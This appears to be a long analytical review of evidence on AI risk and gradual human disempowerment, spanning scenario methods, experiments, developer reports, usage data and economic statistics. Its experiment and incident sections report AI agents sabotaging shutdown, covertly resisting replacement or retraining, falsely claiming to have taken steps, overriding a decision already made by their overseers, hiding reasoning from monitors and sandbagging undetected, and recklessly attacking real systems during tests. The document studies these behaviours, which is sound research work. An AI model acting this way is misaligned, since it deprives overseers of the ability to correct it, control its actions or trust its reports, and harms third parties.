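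They also want forecasters to say how a decision would change the outcome, because a minister can't tell from a 20 per cent chance of disaster whether her policy would help. For example, the imagined health ministry could keep enough trained staff to divide the hospital budget without AI. In Plateau's better ending, the ministry would pay some unnecessary salaries. In Big AI, the staff would let the ministry refuse a supplier that tried to dictate terms. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the staff would make no difference. The policy is worth having if the first two kinds of future are reasonably likely, but it isn't enough for the third.

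The RAND review mostly assumes that investment and progress will continue, and it leaves out the possibility of a long stagnation. Language models drafted most of its text, and some drafts cited papers that did not exist. The researchers found these errors because they could check every reference, the kind of ability that the imagined ministry lost.

### Testing a story

A reader can test a scenario without knowing its probability by asking, at each step, what makes the next one happen. In the story of the failing grid, the engineers retire and the operator does not replace them because the AI system works well, so the loss of skill needs no further explanation. *Great Transition* does less well, since it describes what the global movement would do but not what would bring it together. A gap like this does not make an outcome impossible, but it means the most important step is hoped for rather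 than explained.

The people in a scenario also need reasons to act as they do. Big AI is convincing on this point, because investors gain from closed systems and politicians want to respond to fake videos. The AI Futures Project's later scenario, *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), is harder to believe, though the group calls it a recommendation and not a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Each would have to fear uncontrolled AI more than it wanted to win, and trust that it could catch the other cheating. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, and would therefore probably require an agreement between the two countries. His argument explains why an agreement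 would be valuable, but doesn't show that the two governments would make one.

Someone usually loses at each step, so a good scenario includes what the losers try and why it works or fails. Jedlička's call for branching scenarios asks for this. The protests in Plateau meet this standard because there is a clear reason why they cannot undo the damage. A story in which voters accept losing their jobs without complaint would fail it. So would a hopeful story in which AI companies accept strict limits without lobbying against them.

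A scenario should also name early signs that might not appear. Kokotajlo and colleagues gave dates and numbers, and the Foresight Institute worked with Metaculus, a forecasting website, to turn milestones in its two futures into questions that people can answer. Sarma and colleagues suggest two signs that would undermine the assumption of slow progress: AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own, and AI largely automating more than half of AI research.

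These signs measure how fast AI is advancing, and human influence has to be measured separately. Suppose a government lets AI allocate water during a drought. Two years after the drought ends, anyone could check whether officials are making those decisions again and whether they still know how.

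## Controlled experiments with AI models and their users

Researchers can test in an afternoon whether a current AI model will stop working when told to, while it may take years to find out whether officials have taken a decision back from an AI system. Researchers can also change one feature of the situation at a time, such as the wording of an order, and measure the effect. They can study users in a similar way, by giving an AI tutor or companion to some people and not to others.

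### Orders to shut down

In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit that investigates dangerous AI behaviour, gave models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Some models sabotaged the shutdown to finish the problems. OpenAI's o3 did this often, and sometimes even after the researchers had told it in advance to allow the shutdown.

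In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind investigated whether the models were unsure which instruction mattered more. They repeated the test with Gemini 2.5 Pro, running each version 1,000 times. The model's response counted as compliance only if it immediately asked for the next problem, so trying to save its answers first counted as a failure.

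| What the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown in advance | 7% |
| A shutdown notice may come, and you must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over every other instruction | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace you | 100% |
| Shut down, in a notice that came after the task was complete | 100% |

The clearer wording also worked on o3 and o4-mini, another OpenAI model, neither of which tried to avoid shutdown in 500 runs each. This is good evidence that, at least in this test, these models had no drive to survive strong enough to override clear orders, but it is weaker evidence that clear orders will always work. With no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate could still be up to about 0.3 per cent, which would mean 3,000 failures a day if a million agents received such an order daily. Palisade's own clearer wording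 did not completely eliminate resistance.

In the comments on the post, a reader objected that he was worried by the model's reasoning that it could not finish its task if someone switched it off, because the same is true of almost any task. He argued that developers can forbid harmful shortcuts one at a time but cannot list them all. One of the investigators replied that alignment becomes much more tractable if developers can write down which rules come first and models obey. They disagree mainly about whether models will still put such rules first after training on much longer tasks.

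### Agents that have to step aside

*SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 15 models from six developers to test how agents at work act on decisions about themselves without a direct order. In each scenario, a simulated person and an agent discover a problem that involves the agent, and the person leaves the agent to deal with it. For example, an agent at a hospital pharmacy has to report that its own dose checks are faulty, even though the report will lead to its deactivation.

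In 26.4 per cent of 6,944 runs across 142 scenarios, the agents acted to prevent, delay or reverse their own shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining. In 70 per cent of those cases, or about 18 per cent of all runs, the person never got what they needed. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted in 64 per cent of runs, compared with 4 per cent for the newer Gemini 4 Argon. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small Anthropic model, resisted in 61 per cent, while the larger Claude Opus 5.5 had one of the lowest rates.

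Some of this depends on what counts as delay. Claude Haiku 5.5 handed the decision back to the person in 43 per cent of its cases. Zhang and colleagues count this as delay because the person had already delegated the decision, but anyone who wants people to make the important decisions might prefer an agent that does this. Without those cases, the model's rate would fall to about 35 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro's behaviour is harder to excuse, because it acted covertly in 55 per cent of its cases and nearly nine in ten of them blocked the outcome.

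An overseer who read only the agents' messages would have mistaken many cases of resistance for obedience. In 35 per cent of the cases of resistance, the agent promised to take the necessary step but never did, and in another 9 per cent it falsely claimed to have taken a step.

Agents resisted most, in 69 per cent of runs, when they had to give up access or compute. Shutdown, which earlier researchers had studied most, ranked near the middle for resistance. This matters for gradual disempowerment because a government that wanted to depend less on an AI system would probably cut back its permissions long before deleting it. The minister with the budget system should also avoid asking the system whether to keep it. When agents that had to assess themselves showed self-preservation, they acted covertly in 65 per cent of cases, and checks of which tools they had used caught only about a quarter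 of the covert cases.

Zhang and colleagues also found that when agents had to carry out the unwelcome step themselves, 82 per cent of those that resisted blocked it. When the step was already scheduled and would happen unless the agent interfered, fewer than half did. A simple precaution for people who want to be able to stop an agent is therefore to arrange for the stop to happen by default.

### Survival, the task or a part in a story

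A model that resists replacement might have something like a drive to continue, might only be trying to finish its task, or might be imitating machines from the fiction it was trained on. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by changing what the model stands to lose, what its task requires, or whose interests it serves.

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) looked for resistance in ordinary office computing. Ten models were given seven tasks, each with an approved procedure and a shortcut that usually broke the rules, such as taking another team's budget or interfering with a shutdown control. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1 per cent), and two Gemini models accounted for two thirds of these. The rate rose from 2 to 18 per cent when the approved procedure could not succeed. Telling the models that their own existence was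 at stake made almost no difference. The models took a permitted shortcut less often if it would not help with the task.

These results favour the task explanation. But when the models had an honest way to finish, they broke the rules so rarely that the experiments had little chance of detecting an effect from threatening their existence. Zhang and colleagues started with scenarios that pushed agents towards resistance in eight ways at once. When they replaced permanent deletion with a restricted mode, the share of runs in which resistance blocked the outcome fell from 24 to 12 per cent.

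Their matched pairs of scenarios, which keep the decision the same and change who bears the cost, are more informative.

| Comparison | Rate of resistance or rule-breaking | Explanation it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues: approved procedure works, or cannot succeed | 2% or 18% | Task |
| Zhang and colleagues: a good test score has no consequences, or leads to the agent's replacement | 5% or 24% | Survival |
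| Zhang and colleagues: agent prepares a lie detector for others, or for itself | 7% or 21% | Survival |
| Zhang and colleagues: agent must delete itself, or itself and a free clinic's only notes | 10% or 54% | Concern for other people |

In another pair, agents resisted a cost cut in 51 per cent of runs when it would remove them and in 64 per cent when it would remove an ordinary tool. Much of what looks like self-preservation is therefore resistance to losing something useful. Even the results that suggest a survival motive have another possible explanation, since an agent may act to stay in place because it has work to do. Hinton expects capable agents to develop this subgoal, and *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) explains the test results in the same way.

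Role-play is harder to rule out because some tests encourage it. The prompt in *Survive at All Costs* (2026) introduces a "scenario simulation" and instructs the model to give both the thoughts it would show to users and its "true inner thoughts". A model that responds with a secret wish to survive may only be writing the story the prompt suggests.

In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) showed 23 models 1,000 comparisons between an AI system in use and a slightly better replacement. Each model judged every comparison twice, once as the system in use and once as the replacement. They didn't ask models about their motives, but counted the cases in which a model favoured whichever system it was assigned to be, both times. The rate ranged from 3.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7 per cent for a version of Grok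 4, and 13 of the models exceeded 40 per cent.

The models may have answered differently in each role only because they were acting, but acting would be expected to make them exaggerate in both roles. When the same models judged the comparisons as outsiders, their verdicts mostly matched the answers they had given as the replacement. In the most biased models, the answers given as the system in use were the ones that differed from the outsider verdicts. Acting could still explain this if clinging to a job is easier to imitate than wanting one. A low bias score also doesn't guarantee good judgement. In a version that used real products and their published test results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to be replaced by almost any rival, including weaker ones.

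The wording of the instructions mattered here too. One version of the Qwen3 model changed sides in 77 per cent of comparisons, but in 32 per cent when its instructions told it to accept replacement. The same instruction lowered the rate from 33 to 3 per cent in a version that reasoned before answering. Telling the model to be honest, helpful and harmless had no clear effect on either version.

Training can also produce the behaviour directly. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models that learned from short examples to treat their continued operation as worth preserving and then, in new, longer conversations, argued against being replaced. A model can therefore pick up the language of self-preservation from text without working out that survival would help it achieve anything.

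If models were only playing a role, they should behave no better when they recognise a test. In Anthropic's 2025 experiments, a fictional company planned to replace Claude Opus 4. The model resorted to blackmail in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it stated that it was in a test. This is evidence against pure role-play, although the researchers did not randomly assign which runs the model would consider real. Zhang and colleagues found a much smaller difference when they told agents about the test, with resistance falling from 68 to 60 per cent.

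No single explanation fits all these results, and the right remedy depends on the cause. In the SurvAIval scenarios, threatening agents with restriction instead of deletion cut the share of runs in which they cited their own fate from 10 to 3 per cent, but the share in which they cited the task stayed at 12 per cent. Providing a reliable fallback for the work, or giving the agent less freedom, roughly halved the share of runs citing the task but did not reduce the share citing the agent's own fate.

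### Disobedience on principle

Models may also refuse correction because they think it is wrong. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, put 12 models in a fictional AI laboratory where the team planned an experiment that would remove a model's ability to report on its own inner states. The project lead had already overruled the model's objection.

Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs. It told the team in eight and secretly changed the experiment in the other 11. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once, and the other ten models never interfered secretly in a combined 200 runs. But open interference was common. Claude Opus 4.6 blocked or altered the work without permission in 13 of 20 runs and GPT-5.5 did so in seven, and both told the team.

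If an agent overrides a human decision and says so, people can reverse what it did and change its permissions, but they cannot correct interference they don't know about. Lynch and colleagues searched for situations that would produce failures and adjusted them to particular models, so their figures show that such behaviour exists but are a poor guide to which model is safest.

### What the developers report

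The leading companies publish a safety report, usually called a system card, with each major model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports that the model sometimes worked around broken or restrictive permission checks during internal use. This happened in fewer than one in 10,000 monitored completions, and the aim was to finish the user's task, not to pursue an independent goal. Anthropic still raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of incidents during cybersecurity tests.

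OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from the same month, reports a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own programming tasks. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but the company found it harder to monitor. Models like Astra write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitoring systems check that text for signs of trouble. Astra controls this text better than Sol did and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers told it to underperform on purpose, it could do so without the monitors detecting it. Anthropic likewise lists Mythos 5.1 among its models most capable of controlling their written reasoning and completing hidden side tasks.

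This makes the improvement harder to interpret. Transformer, which covers AI policy, quotes OpenAI's admission that if the model secretly underperformed, "we would likely be unable to catch it". A critic on the forum LessWrong points out in *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* that the company used only three tests to compare how often the two models reason about being graded. Fewer flags could mean that Astra behaves better, or that it recognises tests and conceals more. Telling which is true would probably require a method that doesn't rely on the model's written reasoning.

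Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists four established areas of risk and adds only an "exploratory approach" to misalignment.

### Learning with help

Even obedient AI would not stay subordinate to human purposes if people lost the skills they need to direct it. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), randomised experiments reliably find that people do better work while AI is helping them, but fewer experiments test what they can do afterwards without it.

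*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school pupils in Turkey, who practised maths in four 90-minute sessions. Pupils with an ordinary chatbot solved 48 per cent more practice problems correctly than a control group with only books and notes, but scored 17 per cent lower in an exam without AI. A third group used a tutor built on the same model, which gave hints written with teachers' help instead of answers. They did 127 per cent better than the control group in practice and about as well in the exam.

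Kestin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning*, taught 194 Harvard physics students one topic in class and another at home through a well-designed AI tutor. The students learned more than twice as much from the tutor, in less time. They took the tests immediately after the lessons, so the experiment doesn't show how much they remembered later.

Small differences in the design of an AI tool can greatly affect how much users feel they learn. *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026) followed students who practised conversations with simulated patients for five weeks. After each conversation, the software randomly assigned a way to review it. AI feedback combined with reflection on particular things the students had said raised their rating of how much they learned by 1.29 points on a seven-point scale, from a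 baseline of 4.61. AI feedback combined with a general reflection on the session had almost no effect on the rating. The students gave only 91 ratings, and feeling that they had learned a lot may not mean they became better therapists.

People who can choose what kind of help they get may also choose the kind that teaches them least. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, found that people who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 puzzle items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who had not asked. Weaker players may have been more likely to ask, so the help may not have caused the whole difference. The Turkish experiment avoided this problem by assigning the chatbot at random, and it suggests that an AI system can leave people less skilled while their results improve, as in the ministry. It also suggests that better design can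 prevent much of the harm.

### Companionship

Evidence on loneliness is more mixed. In 2025 OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran a four-week trial with 981 adults, described in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) and *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025). The researchers randomly assigned people to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use.

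People who used the chatbot more each day ended the trial lonelier and more dependent on it, and socialised less. But they chose how much to use it, and lonely people may have talked to it more. Everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so it cannot show whether people would have been better off without one. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), a review, describes studies in which contented users of companion chatbots reported less loneliness and more problematic use. The researchers did not assign the chatbots at random, so these studies cannot show whether the chatbots caused either effect.

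The three-week experiment with flattering chatbots by Ibrahim and colleagues is better evidence of harm, because it compared two kinds of chatbot directly. There is also good evidence of benefit. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz and colleagues (2025) gave a therapy chatbot to 106 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, while 104 others waited. After four weeks, symptoms of depression had fallen by about half among chatbot users with depression, considerably more than among those who waited. Clinical staff supervised the chatbot closely, and the comparison was with no treatment, so the trial provides little evidence about companions that people download on their own.

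### Persuasion

AI can change political opinions in a single conversation. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports experiments with almost 77,000 people in Britain, who rated their agreement with political statements on a 100-point scale before and after talking to a model. A conversation with GPT-4o moved them 2.94 points further than reading a message it had written, or 41 per cent more. These figures imply a shift of about 10 points from the conversation and 7 from the message. A month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of the conversation's effect remained, or about 4 points.

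*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that a persuasive conversation with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by more than 10 percentage points, compared with a conversation about a non-political topic. The approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, so measuring opinions alone could miss some of AI's political influence.

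In these experiments, people knew what the conversation was about and gave it their attention. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) tested a scenario closer to the fear that AI companies will quietly shape public opinion. For eight weeks, a chatbot worked arguments about universal basic income into people's everyday conversations with it. The researchers chose this subject partly because it would come up naturally, and they tried to deliver as much persuasive material as they could.

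For comparison, they had 1,406 other people hold one open conversation with a chatbot that argued against their view. The conversation moved people's views by an average of 0.36 standard deviations (a measure of how widely opinions vary), or 0.49 points on a five-point scale. The average would be the same if 49 people in every 100 had moved one step, such as from "neutral" to "agree", and the rest had not moved. The eight weeks of hidden persuasion had a tenth of the effect, equivalent to about five people in 100 moving one step.

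This should reassure anyone who expects a biased assistant to convert its users without their noticing. But five people in 100 would be 1.5 million in a country with 30 million voters, and a company could promote its view on many subjects for years, although its rivals might promote opposing views.

### From present models to far more capable ones

Whether an AI agent obeys an instruction depends on its training, the instruction's wording and the agent's other goals. There are many exceptions to the claim that machines simply do what people tell them, and one well-documented exception would be enough to refute it.

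These experiments do not show that people will lose control of AI. The agents worked in simulated offices and laboratories, where researchers could read everything they did. Adding one sentence was often enough to change their behaviour, and some of the newest models resisted least. If that continued, far more capable systems might be easier to direct than present ones. But more capable systems may also be better at recognising tests, so the measured rate of resistance could fall while the real rate rose. Experiments on models that people can still supervise also cannot show how a model would behave if people could no longer supervise it.

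Trials with users have a similar limit. If one conversation shifts people's opinions by 4 points, ten might shift them by 40, or the later ones might add nothing. Researchers cannot tell which from a trial of one conversation. Such a trial also changes only a few people and leaves the society around them as it was. A Turkish pupil who had relied on the chatbot could still ask a teacher who had learned maths without one. Kulveit and colleagues worry about what happens when the teacher has relied on one too. To test that, researchers would have to assign AI to whole schools or towns and follow them for years.

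## Records of AI in use, accidents, jobs and energy

More than a billion people already use AI. AI companies store their conversations, and statisticians count the jobs they gain and lose. These records come from real life rather than a simulated office. But nobody chose at random who would use AI, and no experiment has assigned it to whole towns and followed them for years, so when something changes, it is often hard to tell whether AI was the cause.

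### Conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* covers 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Mrinank Sharma and Miles McCain of Anthropic wrote it with Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, who had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

They consider someone disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs about it are false, her value judgements are not really her own, or her actions do not fit her values. In their example, someone must decide whether to support a local project that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might convince her that the forest is worthless scrub, or pressure her into ranking jobs above wildlife when she would not rank them that way herself. It might also draft a public comment for her that misstates her position.

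A transcript rarely shows what someone values, so the researchers mostly rated each conversation's potential to cause these distortions, from none to severe.

| What the conversation could distort | How it happens | A severe case |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The AI confirms or invents false claims | It tells a user he is right about a government plot against him |
| Value judgements | The user lets the AI decide what is right | She trusts only the AI's ethical guidance |
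| Actions | The user lets the AI make personal decisions | He hands over many decisions in several areas of life |

A small Claude model first discarded conversations that had little to do with the question, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model graded the rest. More than 95 per cent of the larger model's grades were within one level of a human rater's. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a severe case graded as moderate counts as a success. The small model also discarded slightly more than a tenth of the conversations that deserved a moderate or severe grade.

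Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The severe forms of the other two were rarer, but each still appeared more than once in 10,000 conversations. Small rates like these can produce large numbers. A chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have

100,000,000 × 0.00076 = 76,000

conversations a day with severe potential to distort beliefs, or almost 28 million a year. The number of people affected would be smaller, since someone with a delusion may come back to it every day.

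About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one distortion, compared with about 5 per cent for health and less than 1 per cent for software development. Software accounted for about 40 per cent of all conversations, so the overall average understates how often people hand over personal decisions when they discuss their private lives. Some users had Claude write every message they sent to a romantic interest, over 50 to 100 exchanges, and Claude told them how many hours to wait before sending each one.

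The researchers also looked for signs that a distortion had actually happened. Users had apparently adopted a false belief and acted on it in 0.048 per cent of conversations, and had taken a step they regretted in 0.018 per cent. Some had sent a message Claude wrote and then complained, "it wasn't me". These rates are probably too low, because people who regret following advice don't always go back and tell the chatbot.

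To see whether the problem was growing, the researchers examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply from about June 2025, but stayed below 10 per cent. Personal topics became more common, but that doesn't fully explain the increase, because the share also rose within those topics. The rise began around the time Anthropic released two new models, but it continued for months.

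The trend may also reflect a change in who rates conversations and why. As models improve, users have fewer plain mistakes to complain about, so troubling conversations could make up a larger share of the rated ones without becoming more common overall. The trend therefore justifies further measurement but is only weak evidence that people are handing over more of their lives to AI.

Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, values or actions. Approval was also above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief, but below average when they regretted something they had done. Approval ratings therefore help a company detect only the harm that users notice. This is a problem for the hopeful futures, in which companies build better AI because customers ask for it.

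Training does not necessarily make the problem worse, though. The researchers tested a preference model, which scores possible answers so that developers can train an assistant to give better ones. On 360 invented prompts, choosing the answers it scored highest did not change the rate of disempowering answers much.

This study would have missed the problem in the imagined health ministry. Under its definition, losing a skill is disempowering only if the person needs that skill to see the world accurately or act on her values. The study's example of a harmless loss is someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. The minister's beliefs about the hospitals might be accurate and the allocations might match her values, so her conversations with the budget system would look harmless. But she can no longer refuse a recommendation, and nobody can see that in a single conversation.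 The low rates are therefore good news about manipulation but weak evidence about gradual disempowerment.

### Accidents during security tests

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations' computer systems. The models were doing cybersecurity exercises that required them to retrieve secret information from a fictional target. They had been told that they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left them connected. The safeguards that Anthropic adds to its public models were off, as is usual in such tests.

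Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed the first three incidents in July. At the time, the company thought they were closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation. It later decided it had relied too much on the models' own account.

The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which published harmful software in a public library that programmers download from. Fifteen outside systems installed it. The investigators restarted the model from several points in the record and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the systems were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but barely changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model, shown the same computer output without the history, were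 much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards continuing and that the model was reckless, meaning it kept pursuing its task even when this could harm people. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise. It became much less likely to continue when the investigators added hints that nobody had authorised the attack. An unreleased research model stopped when it realised where it was, but it carried on in most reruns.

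The investigators found no attempt to hide evidence, no cooperation between models and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. This is evidence that, at least in these cases, the behaviour came from the task rather than from a secret wish for power. But an AI system can mislead its overseers without trying to hide anything. When Anthropic gave the Mythos 5 record to a new automated monitor that reads models' written reasoning, the monitor concluded from that reasoning that everything was simulated and raised no alarm. Mythos 5 was also more willing to admit possible harm when the investigators told it that no outsider would see its answers.

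Nobody can calculate a reliable accident rate from these incidents. Anthropic searched about 481 million records and found no other case as severe, but most of those records came from models that had no opportunity to attack anyone. An earlier search covered about 141,000 security tests in which models might have reached the internet, but it missed a group of tests that included the fourth incident.

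Such accidents also happen without a faulty set-up. In July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a case reported by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after testers deliberately gave it internet access.

People corrected the systems afterwards. Anthropic notified the affected organisations, added new tests and tightened its monitoring. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models. This is progress, though the newer models took such actions only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation, so it is hard to know what they would do in a real case. Anthropic admits that its tests before release had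 given no warning of misalignment this severe. Most of the evidence comes from the company itself, but METR has begun an independent investigation with access to the records and staff.

### Call centres and first jobs

Call-centre work is mostly conversation, so it is a natural place to look for early job losses from AI. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, by the workforce data company Revelio Labs, reports that employment in the industry was 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak. In the company's 70 quarterly readings since 2009, employment was lower than a year earlier only in the last eight.

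In middle-income countries, call-centre employment grew in step with other office and administrative jobs until OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Since then it has stalled or fallen while the other jobs have kept growing, so a general slump in office work would not explain the change. AI is a plausible cause. One large operator hopes to save €150 to €170 million a year through AI and other cost-cutting. But customers have also moved to websites and apps, and some companies may have hired too many people during the pandemic.

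Workers who leave call centres usually do not move to better jobs. In the middle-income countries, half of those who change jobs go into other customer service, sales or office work, mostly for lower pay. Only 10.8 per cent move into technical support, software and similar fields, where median pay is 7 to 13 per cent higher.

Contact centres and business process companies in the Philippines added about 60,000 workers in 2025 and employed 1.68 million, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). This figure and the global decline can both be accurate, because the Philippine figure covers only one country and also includes back-office work. Revelio Labs found that the decline began in rich countries, so companies may be closing offices there and moving some of the remaining work to Manila.

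Emma Harrington, an economist quoted by Fortune (2026), suggests that people can sell their work abroad more easily when software helps with language. An earlier study found that automatic translation of eBay listings raised exports by 17.5 per cent. If she is right, AI might create call-centre jobs in the Philippines while destroying them elsewhere, at least until it can handle the calls by itself.

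The economist J. C. Punongbayan warns in his Straits Times article that industry totals cannot show the effect of AI alone, because hiring might have been stronger without it. The industry has cut its target for 2028 from 2.5 million workers to at most 2.14 million, but he thinks the original target was too ambitious. American proposals to discourage companies from moving call centres abroad could also reduce hiring.

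In the United States as a whole, AI has had little visible effect on employment. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) at the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, found small and somewhat mixed effects on jobs and small effects on productivity. They did most of their analysis in June and note that most companies used AI lightly or not at all, so the figures provide little evidence about the effects of heavy use. A June assessment by Yale's Budget Lab, described in The Straits Times, found no clear relationship between AI use and changes in employment.

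Young workers may be an exception. According to the same article, a Stanford study of American payroll data up to June 2026 found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 had lagged in occupations exposed to AI, mainly because companies hired fewer of them. The Stanford researchers call this an early, descriptive sign and do not claim that AI caused it.

AI can help inexperienced workers most and still reduce the hiring of young people. In a 2025 study of customer support, an AI assistant raised the number of problems workers solved per hour by 15 per cent, with the largest gains among the least experienced. If 100 workers each become 15 per cent more productive, about 87 of them can do the same amount of work (100 / 1.15). An employer with no additional customers can then save money by not replacing the next 13 people who leave, which reduces openings for young applicants without any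 layoffs.

Weak hiring of beginners could make it harder to keep AI subordinate to people, even if total employment holds up. People learn to recognise bad decisions partly by doing simpler work first, and the imagined ministry lost its judgement because it didn't replace officials who retired. Punongbayan recommends paid apprenticeships for this reason. A company that pays for apprenticeships while its rivals rely on AI bears a cost they avoid, so governments might have to share it.

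### How much of AI research AI does

AI companies were among the first to use agents heavily, so other workplaces may come to resemble them. OpenAI published its latest figures in November in *Research acceleration* (2026). The table gives the share of tasks that agents completed without help, as reported by The Rundown AI in *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
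|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These shares could have risen without any improvement in the agents, because researchers also changed which tasks they delegated. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but only 25 per cent of complex programming for running finished models. Agents given equal numbers of each would succeed 52 per cent of the time, and the same agents would succeed 65.5 per cent of the time if three quarters of their tasks were checks. Better agents probably explain part of the actual increase, but the published totals can't show how much.

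OpenAI's researchers find agents useful. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40 per cent of their team's staff in exchange for three months' access to the best agents. But in interviews, researchers complained about the agents' judgement and sloppy output. They credited people with the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, though they said OpenAI's programming agent had helped produce key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

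People also still direct the work. OpenAI wrote in an earlier September report with the same main title that people set its research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to release a system. More than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, according to Fortune (2026).

The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26 per cent of AI research and development at Anthropic in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Leading a task means completing most of it from a broad instruction under human supervision, but Claude supplied some of the ratings behind the figure itself. METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, but its study was not a controlled experiment, and Anthropic removed much of the most informative evidence from the published version.

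Google DeepMind gave a more modest account in October. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), it had seen no significant acceleration in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. The three companies measure different things, so their percentages are not directly comparable. All three report that AI does a large and growing part of the work and that people still choose its direction.

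Whether people can keep doing so depends on how well they can check the agents' work. On 6 October, OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. The quick correction is encouraging, but mathematics is unusually easy to check because computers can verify formal proofs. Few research decisions can be checked this way. If agents proposed changes to a safety monitor that contained subtle flaws, the laboratory might find out only when the monitor failed.

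Falling rates of human intervention will be hard to interpret for the same reason as the yearly decline in recommendations that the ministry's officials sent back. Researchers may step in less because the agents make fewer mistakes, or because the researchers no longer notice them.

### What a bust would cost

Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet, which are all building data centres, invested about $97 billion in 2020 and more than $400 billion in 2025. In *Financing the AI Buildout*, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) projects that they will invest more than $800 billion in 2026, which would for the first time exceed the cash their operations generate. He estimates that American data centres will cost an average of 3.6 per cent of GDP a year between 2025 and 2032, a larger share than the railways or the national highways took during their booms.

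The AI boom has so far done surprisingly little for the American economy. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) uses the Federal Reserve's model to estimate how the economy would have developed without the boom. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was 1.3 per cent of GDP above its earlier trend. About three quarters of this went on imports, which add nothing to American GDP, so the direct effect was about 0.3 per cent of GDP. Higher share prices brought the total to about 0.6 per cent.

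If the boom ended and AI shares lost their gains, growth in the model would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second. Furman describes this as "nothing resembling a recession". Much of the damage from cancelled orders would fall on the countries that make the equipment.

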